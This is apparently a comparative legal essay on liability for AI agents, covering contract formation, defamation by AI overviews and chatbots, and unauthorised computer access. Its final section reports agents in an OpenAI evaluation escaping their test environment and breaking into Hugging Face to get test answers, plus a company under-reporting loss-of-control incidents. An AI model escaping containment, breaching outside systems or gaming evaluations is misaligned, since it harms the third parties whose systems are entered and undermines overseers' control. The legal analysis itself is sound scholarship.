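American legislatures decided that software can form contracts before most of these disputes arose. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a human. California has the same rule, in the text that FindLaw lists as current in January 2026. But the section leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law and has no rule for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

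The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. The text, published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, and the user cannot avoid this merely because the result was unexpected.

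Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this rule. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The drafters also considered a rule on how to establish the state of mind of someone who contracts through software, the issue that divided the judges in *Quoine*. They left the matter to judges because they could not fit one rule to differing national laws.

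### A €500 limit and a €5,000 order

Suppose Jonas, who runs a café, tells his shopping agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most €500. The agent orders one for €5,000 from an online shop. The shop's sales are also automated, and nobody there knows about the limit. In one version of the case, the grinder is a professional model worth €5,000. In the other, it is worth €500, and someone at the shop accidentally added a zero to the price.

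| Approach | Grinder worth €5,000 | Grinder worth €500 |
|---|---|---|
| American statutes | Jonas must pay | Jonas must pay unless ordinary contract law excuses the mistake |
| *Quoine*, majority | Jonas must pay | Jonas must pay unless the shop knew of the error and exploited it |
| *Quoine*, Lord Mance | Jonas must pay | Jonas can probably cancel |
| Germany | Jonas must pay unless he can rescind for mistake | The same |
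| UN model law with article 8 | Jonas must pay | The shop probably cannot enforce the order |

In the first version, the outcome is much the same everywhere because the shop received an ordinary order at an ordinary price. Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, Jonas's belief that the agent would respect the limit, like the customers' belief that the exchange would not fail, is a mistake about how the deal would come about, not about its terms. If the agent had mentioned the €500 limit in its messages to the shop, Jonas would have a much better case, especially in Germany, where a court would ask how a human reader would have understood those messages.

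Jonas has one more argument under German law. Section 119 of the Civil Code lets people rescind a declaration they did not mean to make, although section 122 makes them compensate the other side for relying on it. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let a seller rescind the sale of a laptop because software had changed the price he entered, €2,650, to €245 on his website. Jonas could argue that software likewise changed his €500 to €5,000. The shop would answer that the laptop software garbled a number, whereas the agent chose a different product, and the code does not normally release people from poor choices. The shop's argument seems stronger, but the 2005 case does not settle the question.

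If Jonas were buying for his home, he could usually avoid the argument, since consumers in the EU and Britain can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. Businesses have no such general right.

Jonas would often have been better off sending an employee. An employer is generally not bound when an employee exceeds a spending limit, unless the employer gave the seller reason to think the employee had authority to spend more. When the employer is not bound, the seller can usually claim against the employee instead. A seller cannot sue software, which is a fair reason to hold Jonas to the software's order when he would not be held to an employee's, and the two rules would be hard to reconcile without it.

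### When nobody chose the price

*Quoine* is a poor guide to AI agents because Boonen had chosen the disputed price himself, whereas nobody chose the €5,000 in Jonas's case. The developer trained a general-purpose model without knowing about Jonas or the shop, and Jonas had expressly ruled out that price. The trial judge in *Quoine* foresaw this difficulty and expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

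IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's digital regulator, reports the views of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. The group thought existing law could handle many cases. When an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat its acts as carrying out the intention of the person who gave the instructions. When it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act. The group left open whether *Quoine* applies to AI agents. If it did, those in control of an agent might escape responsibility simply because the agent behaved unexpectedly. The group also had doubts about Lord Mance's approach, because the outcome would depend on what a particular court thought commercially reasonable.

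An agent's account of why it acted may not help the court. Many models write out reasoning before they act, but IMDA warns that this text may not accurately record how the model reached its decision. Some members of the group suggested a simpler approach, in which anyone who uses an agent could be taken to have accepted the risk, because everyone knows that today's agents behave unpredictably. This is close to article 7 of the model law, and it would make Jonas pay without any inquiry into what a programmer knew.

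The German approach works better for AI agents, at least when the dispute is about what a message meant, because the court looks at how the recipient could understand it. The court still has to treat the message as the user's own, though. That was easy in 2012, because the airline had set up a system that simply repeated what the customer had typed, but it is harder when the system decides what to order.

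Parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on rules beforehand. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agents' purchases weekly and that negotiates a right to reverse any purchase within that week. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses on behalf of the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* was still a working draft in May 2026.

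This helps companies that can negotiate. A consumer usually has to accept the developer's terms, which may warn that the agent can behave unexpectedly and make the consumer bear the loss. Singapore's working group was unsure how far such disclaimers should go. It listed the protection of weaker parties for further study, along with who should pay when an agent causes harm that nobody could have foreseen.

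## Who is liable for false statements an AI generates?

A false statement generated by an AI system usually harms someone who had no dealings with the system, unlike Jonas, who chose to use the shopping agent that bought the wrong coffee grinder. The person harmed has nobody to sue unless a court treats the text as the statement of a legal person, normally the company that runs the system. Courts in Germany, the United States and China have ruled on such claims since 2025, and they disagree about how much it matters that no human wrote or believed the words.

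### A Munich publisher and a scam that never happened

In January 2026, when people typed the name of the German online book and magazine shop Verlagshaus24 into Google, one of the suggested search terms included "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Those who chose it saw an AI overview, a summary that Google's software generates and places above the ordinary links. On 20 January the overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for victims. Its first source was a law firm's warning about other companies, which did not mention the shop.

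The publishing house behind the shop and a related publisher sent Google a formal demand on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. The publishers also applied for an interim injunction, a provisional order a court can make without a full trial. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted most of what they requested on 28 May.

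The order bans eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the related publisher. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and the judges declined to limit the ban to Germany. The disputed versions had stopped appearing by then, but the judges thought Google's algorithms might produce them again. They rejected a request concerning an alleged link to a debt collector, which they did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and another concerning a sentence that neither overview contained.

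### From a rule on property to a search engine

Newer European law helped neither side. The judges held that the EU's AI Act, so far as it already applied, only lets people complain to a regulator and does not affect their claims under national law. Google relied on the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation. It protects companies from liability for other people's content that they merely store, until they learn that the content is illegal. The judges replied that the regulation does not stop a national court from ordering a company to end an infringement, and that Google had also done more than store this text.

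That left the Civil Code, where section 1004 lets an owner demand that others stop interfering with their property, even if nobody has been careless. German courts long ago extended it by analogy to the rights that section 823 protects. Those include "some other right", which the courts read as covering a company's business reputation. The publishers therefore did not have to show that anyone at Google was at fault. The German restriction on claims for pure economic loss did not apply either, because the publishers claimed injury to a protected right. This use of analogy is compatible with the judges' refusal to extend strict liability in the same way, because an order to stop burdens a defendant much less than damages do.

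The harder question was whether Google had caused the interference itself. The Federal Court of Justice had decided in 2018 that an ordinary search engine only contributes to the harm that other people's web pages cause, and that it has to act only after somebody reports an infringement that is obvious at first sight. The court was lenient because a search engine cannot check the whole web and the internet would be unusable without search engines.

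LG München I found that neither reason applied to the overview. Google can compare the overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors. Users can navigate the web with links alone, so the overview is convenient but not necessary. Above all, the overview went beyond listing results. It answered a question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected with them. Since Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, the court treated the text as Google's own statement.

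Google objected that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that a summary would save little time if users had to check it against every link.

The judgment's most persuasive argument is that Google's position would have left a gap. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the cited pages for an accusation that was not in them, so if Google had been liable only for obvious infringements, perhaps nobody would have had to stop the accusation. But this argument supports liability only for what the AI invented. The ban also covers complaints that may have come from customer reviews, such as that the publisher demanded payment twice. The judges held that Google had adopted these complaints by rewording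 them, and that anonymous reviews did not show them to be true. On that reasoning, a company that accurately summarises a false web page could be liable along with the page's author.

The judges treated the text as Google's own when deciding liability, but much less so when weighing free speech, which is hard to reconcile. German law protects harsh opinions, even unfounded ones, and the judges classed some of the disputed sentences as opinions. They still gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, partly because the opinions rested on false facts and partly because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. A possible defence is that Google was mainly pursuing its business. Even so, the absence of a human author counted against Google, whereas it has helped defendants in American cases.

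The judges found that the publishers had complained to Google, so they did not decide whether it would have been liable before receiving a complaint. They suggested that a duty to check might arise only after one. They awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an order. To recover lost sales, the publishers would normally have to prove fault under section 823.

Google announced an appeal on 12 June, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), and called the errors "specific and narrow". The appeal appears to be undecided.

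### Four days later in Berlin

On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court of the same rank, took a different view of the same product. A perfume company had complained that when people asked Google for "scent twins" of its brands, they received a list of cheap imitations with links to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks and competing unfairly.

Under EU trademark law, a company uses a mark only if it controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that Google met neither condition. In their view, an attentive user sees an AI overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to produce its own content, so Google did not need to distance itself from the text. The content depended on what others had published, and Google had no decisive influence over it. The unfair competition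 claim failed mainly because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete.

The two rulings conflict less than headlines might suggest. The Berlin court applied a narrower test from trademark law. The imitations did appear on the websites that the AI summarised, whereas the link between the Munich publishers and a scam appeared nowhere. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. A Berlin judge could distinguish the perfume case on any of these grounds if a defamed company sued there.

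Even so, the courts disagreed about how ordinary users understand an AI answer and whether Google controls its content, and both treated these questions as important. The Munich court thought that users read a finished answer and that Google controls the system that wrote it, while the Berlin court thought that users read a digest of other people's pages and that Google does not control what the digest says. Neither court relied on a survey of users. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks the Berlin view is arguably closer to how AI search works, and warns that liability for every generated answer would encourage companies to suppress too much. That concern is fair but weaker when a company has received a specific complaint and can check it against a handful of pages.

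Several other German courts have moved in Munich's direction. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from spreading a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law the same month, and that the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law in May 2026. Vetrugno describes these rulings as convergence, though the description would be more convincing if it took account of Berlin.

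### What an American plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, a person who sues for defamation must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to somebody else. The Constitution also requires them to prove fault. A private individual must normally show at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, which is difficult when a model composed the statement and no employee read it.

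Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was the first to take a claim over an AI-generated false statement to judgment. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false allegation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The journalist had the real court papers, soon realised the allegation was false and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

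The Georgia judge asked whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, and whether this journalist had. ChatGPT displayed warnings about its accuracy, and Walters did not rebut the evidence of OpenAI's expert. Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent information. The judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

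The result in Walters's case is easy to accept because the only reader was a sceptical journalist and Walters lost nothing. A rule that a general warning always protects the company would be much harder to accept, because the person named in the false statement did not agree to the warning and may lose customers who ignored it.

A Delaware court has since allowed a stronger claim to proceed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google on X in December 2023 that its chatbot had tied him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024 and sent letters that reached Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He alleges that Google's AI tools generated 22 more falsehoods between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including allegations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting. Google did not contend that any of them was true. It asked the court to dismiss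 the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown who read the statements, what harm they did or that anyone at Google acted with actual malice.

In July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A Delaware complaint survives if success is possible, even if it is not probable (Adams, 2026). The judge found it possible that the letters to Google had identified the same falsehoods and reached staff who could have stopped them but did nothing. The judge would not consider Google's disclaimers yet, because there was no evidence of what they contained or who had seen them.

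The judge's reasoning about the AI's supposed confession is less convincing. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" sending falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had confessed to a bias against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that Starbuck could not call the tool a fabricator and also rely on its confession. The judge accepted the confession for the time being because nobody had yet produced evidence of what the AI could know about itself. But chatbots can fabricate confessions as easily as criminal records, so this one is unlikely to survive expert evidence.

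Google also suggested that Starbuck had manipulated the system into producing the confession. A Munich court considered a similar point in a copyright case. It held that the operator of a language model is liable for infringing outputs when the user's request was simple, but may not be if the user provoked them, according to a summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. An appeal is pending. The same distinction would be useful in defamation cases, although the user who provokes a false statement is often the plaintiff collecting evidence, and what other users saw matters more.

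The Delaware ruling did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, which Google had assumed for this motion only. The judge also took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's would ultimately succeed. Google did not rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American statute that protects websites from liability for content that others provide. If it does later, a court will have to decide whether the AI's text came from others or from Google, much as the judges in Munich and Berlin did.

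In a third case, the court has ruled only on procedure. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after its AI overview listed Wolf River among companies that the state's attorney general had supposedly sued. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River was not a party to the settlements the overview described. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that it had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private plaintiff, its case will be a better test than Walters's, because the company could win by proving negligence and claims to have lost customers.

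### A wrong answer in Hangzhou

In China, which has had a civil code since 2021, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user who had received false information from a chatbot. The user, surnamed Liang, asked the chatbot about a university's campuses in June 2025. When Liang objected to the answer, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. Chinese media reported the ruling in January 2026.

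The court held that the chatbot could not make a promise because it was not a legal person, and that its offer was not a promise by the company. (The Air Canada ruling was based on carelessness, not on a promise.) The court also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The company had warned users that answers might be wrong and taken the usual technical steps to improve accuracy, and Liang had not shown actual loss.

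The Hangzhou approach is compatible with the Munich ruling, because Liang was a user who had seen the warnings, while the publishers took no part in the conversation. A person who asks a chatbot a question can reasonably be expected to show some caution, but a shop that the chatbot calls a fraud has no opportunity to do so. The standard of care is the weaker part of the Hangzhou approach, since "usual technical steps" lets the industry decide much of what counts as careful.

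### One rumour about rats

Suppose an AI overview confuses two cafés with similar names and states that inspectors closed one because of rats, when they had closed the other. The misidentified café complains, but nothing happens for six weeks, and it loses €20,000 in trade.

| Court follows | To have the statement stopped | To recover the €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich ruling | The café shows that the overview appeared; the company must prove the rats | The café must also prove fault and that the overview caused the loss |
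| Georgia ruling | Unlikely before a full trial | The café must prove negligence, a reader who took the claim as fact, and the loss |
| Delaware ruling | Unlikely before a full trial | Much the same, but without proof that a reader believed it |

The German café would probably get the statement removed within months, whereas American judges are reluctant to ban speech before a trial because of the First Amendment. Damages would be hard to win in both countries. The software writes a new text for each search, so the café may not be able to find out how many customers saw the claim about rats or whether it kept them away. The ignored complaint would be evidence of carelessness in Germany and might even support a finding of actual malice in America. For statements made before the complaint, the café would have to argue that it is careless to run a system known to invent things, which is roughly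 the argument that failed for Walters.

### Quick answers that bind nobody

German courts have so far been faster than American ones. The Munich injunction came about four months after the overview appeared, while Walters waited two years for a judgment. More than two and a half years after Starbuck first complained, his case had only survived a motion to dismiss. The comparison somewhat overstates Germany's speed, because an interim injunction requires much less evidence than a claim for damages. Some American claims also end without a ruling, as when Starbuck and Meta settled his suit over its AI in August 2025.

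None of these decisions binds other courts. American defamation law varies by state, so Georgia courts could continue to consider whether the reader believed the statement while Delaware courts do not. Only the constitutional rules on fault are the same in every state.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice could settle the disagreement for the whole country, but the Munich and Berlin cases cannot reach it in their present form because German procedure does not allow a final appeal in interim injunction cases. The publishers or the perfume company would have to bring full proceedings first. The Hamm case can go there because the judges gave permission to appeal. But the Hamm court applied unfair competition law, so the Federal Court of Justice could decide the case without ruling on whether a company defamed by AI can use section 1004 against the operator.

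## Who is liable when an AI agent enters a computer system without permission?

Disputes over what AI systems write have so far mostly been civil lawsuits, but entering a computer system without permission is also a crime in England, France, Germany and the United States. The statutes are written for a person who enters on purpose. An AI agent may enter because its user sent it to a website whose owner had banned the agent, or because it got in on its own while working on another task.

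### Amazon and the shopping agent

Perplexity, an American AI company, offers a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. It includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which can look for goods on a website and buy them. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want the Assistant in its online store. It later sent a cease-and-desist letter and set up technical blocks, but Comet's users continued to shop there. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the dispute centred on the short text software uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity declined to use text that would reveal the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked it.

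In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

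Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a social network that had accessed Facebook with users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit had held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, Judge Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both statutes. She barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

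At the hearing in June, the appeal judges were unsure what to compare the Assistant to. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report that the investment site Stockopedia carried.

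### Why the user was the one who entered

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The US Supreme Court had defined "access" in 2021 as entering a computer system or a part of one. The judges concluded that Perplexity itself had not entered Amazon's system, because only the browser on the user's computer exchanged data with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the browser.

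Amazon also argued that Perplexity itself entered the site through the Assistant, since Perplexity's servers decided what the Assistant did there. The judges rejected this too. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In their view, the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

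The second step is less conclusive than it sounds, because calling the Assistant a tool rather than a person does not settle who was using it. The user and Perplexity both had some control over it, since the user set the task and Perplexity chose each action. The deciding factors were where the software ran and a concern about criminal law.

The judges addressed that concern through the rule of lenity, under which American courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Because the same words define the crime and the civil claim, the rule protected Perplexity even though nobody was prosecuting it. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, a shopper who had asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, which they thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit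 Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their view that liability would need an interpretation "far afield from the statute's purpose" of preventing hacking.

The judges distinguished the Power Ventures decision rather than overruling it, reasoning that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

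The ruling is weakest on the California statute. That statute also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers sent the browser instructions for what to do on Amazon's site, which looks much like causing input. The judges nevertheless held that the user was the person accessing or causing the access. California's courts do not have to follow their interpretation of the statute.

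Two groups that had supported Perplexity in court welcomed the ruling. EFF, a digital rights organisation, thought it legally and technically right, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University called it a win for user control. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. Amazon complained in its petition that website owners could no longer set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court rejected the petition on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

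The ruling came nine months after Amazon sued, and few courts dealing with AI have settled a point of law so quickly. It binds the federal trial courts of the western states, including California, where many AI companies are based.

### A line that nobody can see

The judges decided a narrow point and stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other questions they did not need to decide, such as whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation and whether Amazon had lost $5,000. A footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its contracts with its customers. The most important open question is whether a developer would itself be entering a computer system if it had more control over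 its agent or if its servers contacted a website directly.

In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that providers become the responsible actor if they cross an "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. Wu (2026) makes a related complaint in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that many agents now run on their provider's computers and that where the software runs is a poor guide to who is acting.

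Suppose two people ask their agents to buy the same kettle from the same shop, which has banned AI agents. The first agent runs in a browser on a laptop, and the second runs in its provider's data centre. Both follow their instructions. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the first agent's provider has not entered the shop's system, but the second agent's provider may have committed a federal crime. The shoppers and the shop may not know where either agent runs. It is hard to defend treating such similar cases so differently, although the law firm Ropes & Gray sensibly advises developers to take the software's location into account for now.

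Wu would instead ask whose purposes the agent was serving. A provider whose agent carries out the user's task would share the user's right to enter, but would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This would treat the two kettle cases alike. A website cannot see what the user asked for, but Wu replies that it can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the remaining evidence during litigation. The proposal works well for shopping agents but is less useful when an agent does something that neither its user nor its provider wanted.

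### Agents that nobody sent

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain the answers to the test. No human had told them to break into any system. *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that models made by Anthropic had also escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems.

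Perplexity was saved by the question of who "accessed" the computer, but OpenAI is in a worse position on that question. No outside user set the task, and the agents were part of OpenAI's own experiment, so it is hard to name anyone else who "accessed" Hugging Face. OpenAI is in a much better position on intent. Perplexity knew that its Assistant was visiting Amazon. To convict OpenAI under the federal Act, prosecutors would have to show that someone working for the company intended to enter Hugging Face.

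California's civil suit against OpenAI avoids this problem. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and ignored warning signs. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public of only 27. The other claim is that OpenAI's way of developing AI is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

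Neither claim requires the state to prove that anybody meant to break into Hugging Face. It is enough that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", a phrase quoted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI can hardly argue that the agents acted by themselves, because a California statute bars that defence in civil cases.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, it may be hard to solve, but it is also harder to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

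The deception claim looks stronger than the public nuisance claim because it depends on what the company told the public, which the court can check against the company's records. California's definition of public nuisance comes from its Civil Code of 1872, whose broad wording works much like a general clause, and courts have extended it a long way. In 2017 a state appeal court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend that state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. The lead paint was still on the walls when the California court ruled, but the intrusion at Hugging Face is over, so Bonta has to persuade the court that OpenAI's continuing research is itself the nuisance.

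Bonta wants orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the practices he complains of, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If each incident were one violation, eighty incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a misleading promise once for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion.

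A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

The Commission would be using the EU's AI Act, which may not cover the escaped agents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before an AI system or model goes on the market. In October The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that some lawyers thought this put the agents beyond the Act's reach. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. The companies could reply that the Act defines such testing as a trial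 outside the laboratory to gather data, and that they had not planned one. On that reading, the Act would apply to a company that deliberately tests its agents on the open internet but not to one that lets them out by accident, which would be odd for a law about risk. In any case, the exemption is a weak defence for models that a company is already selling.

### Four hacking laws and the person they look for

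Legislatures in all four countries made hacking a crime within a few years of each other.

| Country | Statute | What the offender does | What the offender has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | Accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtains information | Intent to access |
| Germany | Criminal Code, section 202a, added in 1986 | Gains access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection | Intent, which can include accepting the risk |
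| France | Penal Code, article 323-1, from a law of 1988 | Enters a data system, or stays in it, without any right to | Knowledge of having no right |
| England | Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | Makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access to data | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised |

The outcome for Perplexity could differ among these countries, but the differences would not follow the division between civil law and common law. In Germany, the data in a shopper's Amazon account are meant for the shopper, who logs in with a valid password, so Perplexity probably has not overcome any protection. French law, unlike German law, does not require the intruder to defeat a security measure. In 1994 the Paris appeal court thought it enough that the owner had made clear that access was restricted, and Amazon's letter did that. The English offence involves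 making any computer perform a function, and Perplexity's servers do so whenever they instruct the user's browser. In France and England, Perplexity could still argue that the account holder's consent gave it a right to enter.

None of the four offences in the table punishes someone for merely failing to contain an agent, which is an obstacle to any prosecution over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under section 15 of the German Criminal Code, carelessness is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one, and article 121-3 of the French Penal Code contains a similar rule. The American Act does punish some reckless damage to computers, but only if the offender entered the system intentionally.

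German law comes closest to holding the people behind such an agent criminally liable. It counts *bedingter Vorsatz*, in which a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it, as a form of intent. If an engineer had watched agents escape before and ran the next test anyway, a prosecutor could try to show that the engineer had accepted another escape. The engineer would answer that they trusted the new safeguards to work, which would be negligence rather than intent even if that trust was misplaced. The prosecutor would also have to charge an individual rather than the company.

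French law punishes staying in a computer system without permission as well as entering it. In 2012 Olivier Laurelli, a blogger, found thousands of documents from France's food safety agency through a Google search. The agency had failed to protect them, so the courts did not convict him of unlawful entry. But Laurelli had noticed that the site's home page asked for a password and kept downloading, and in 2015 the Cour de cassation upheld his conviction for staying in the system. An engineer who discovers that an agent is inside another company's system and lets it continue might be guilty on the same basis, even if nobody expected the agent to enter.

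### Lenity and the ban on analogy

German judges may not fill gaps in criminal law by analogy the way they can in private law, where they extended section 1004 to protect a company's reputation. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows punishment only if a law already made the act a crime when the person committed it. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to mean that courts may not read a criminal statute beyond the ordinary meaning of its words. In 2008 it overturned a ruling against a driver who had sped off while a police officer was leaning into the car. The lower courts had applied a harsher penalty for carrying a "weapon", but the Constitutional Court held that a car is not a weapon in ordinary language.

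Under the German ban, a judge who finds two possible meanings within the ordinary sense of a word may still choose the one that is worse for the defendant, while under the rule of lenity an American judge who cannot resolve the doubt is supposed to choose the milder one. So if "accesses" could fairly describe what Perplexity's servers did, a German court applying the same text could have read it that way. But the German ban is in the constitution, and a defendant can enforce it against any court, whereas lenity is a principle of interpretation that judges apply unevenly. McCarthy remarks that courts enforcing the federal hacking law "always seem to forget" lenity.

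In practice the two countries reach similar results, and so does England. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used a British Telecom engineer's password to explore Prestel, an early online service. Parliament had not yet made hacking a crime, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, on the theory that the stolen password was a false "instrument". The House of Lords held in 1988 that the forgery statute did not fit, and the two men went free. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later. German judges had also declined to stretch an existing statute in 1899, when they held that electricity was not a "thing" that could be stolen, and the legislature made taking it an offence the following year. The French Cour de cassation, by contrast, held in 1912 that a customer could steal electricity under the ordinary law of theft, despite the principle that judges must interpret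 criminal statutes strictly.

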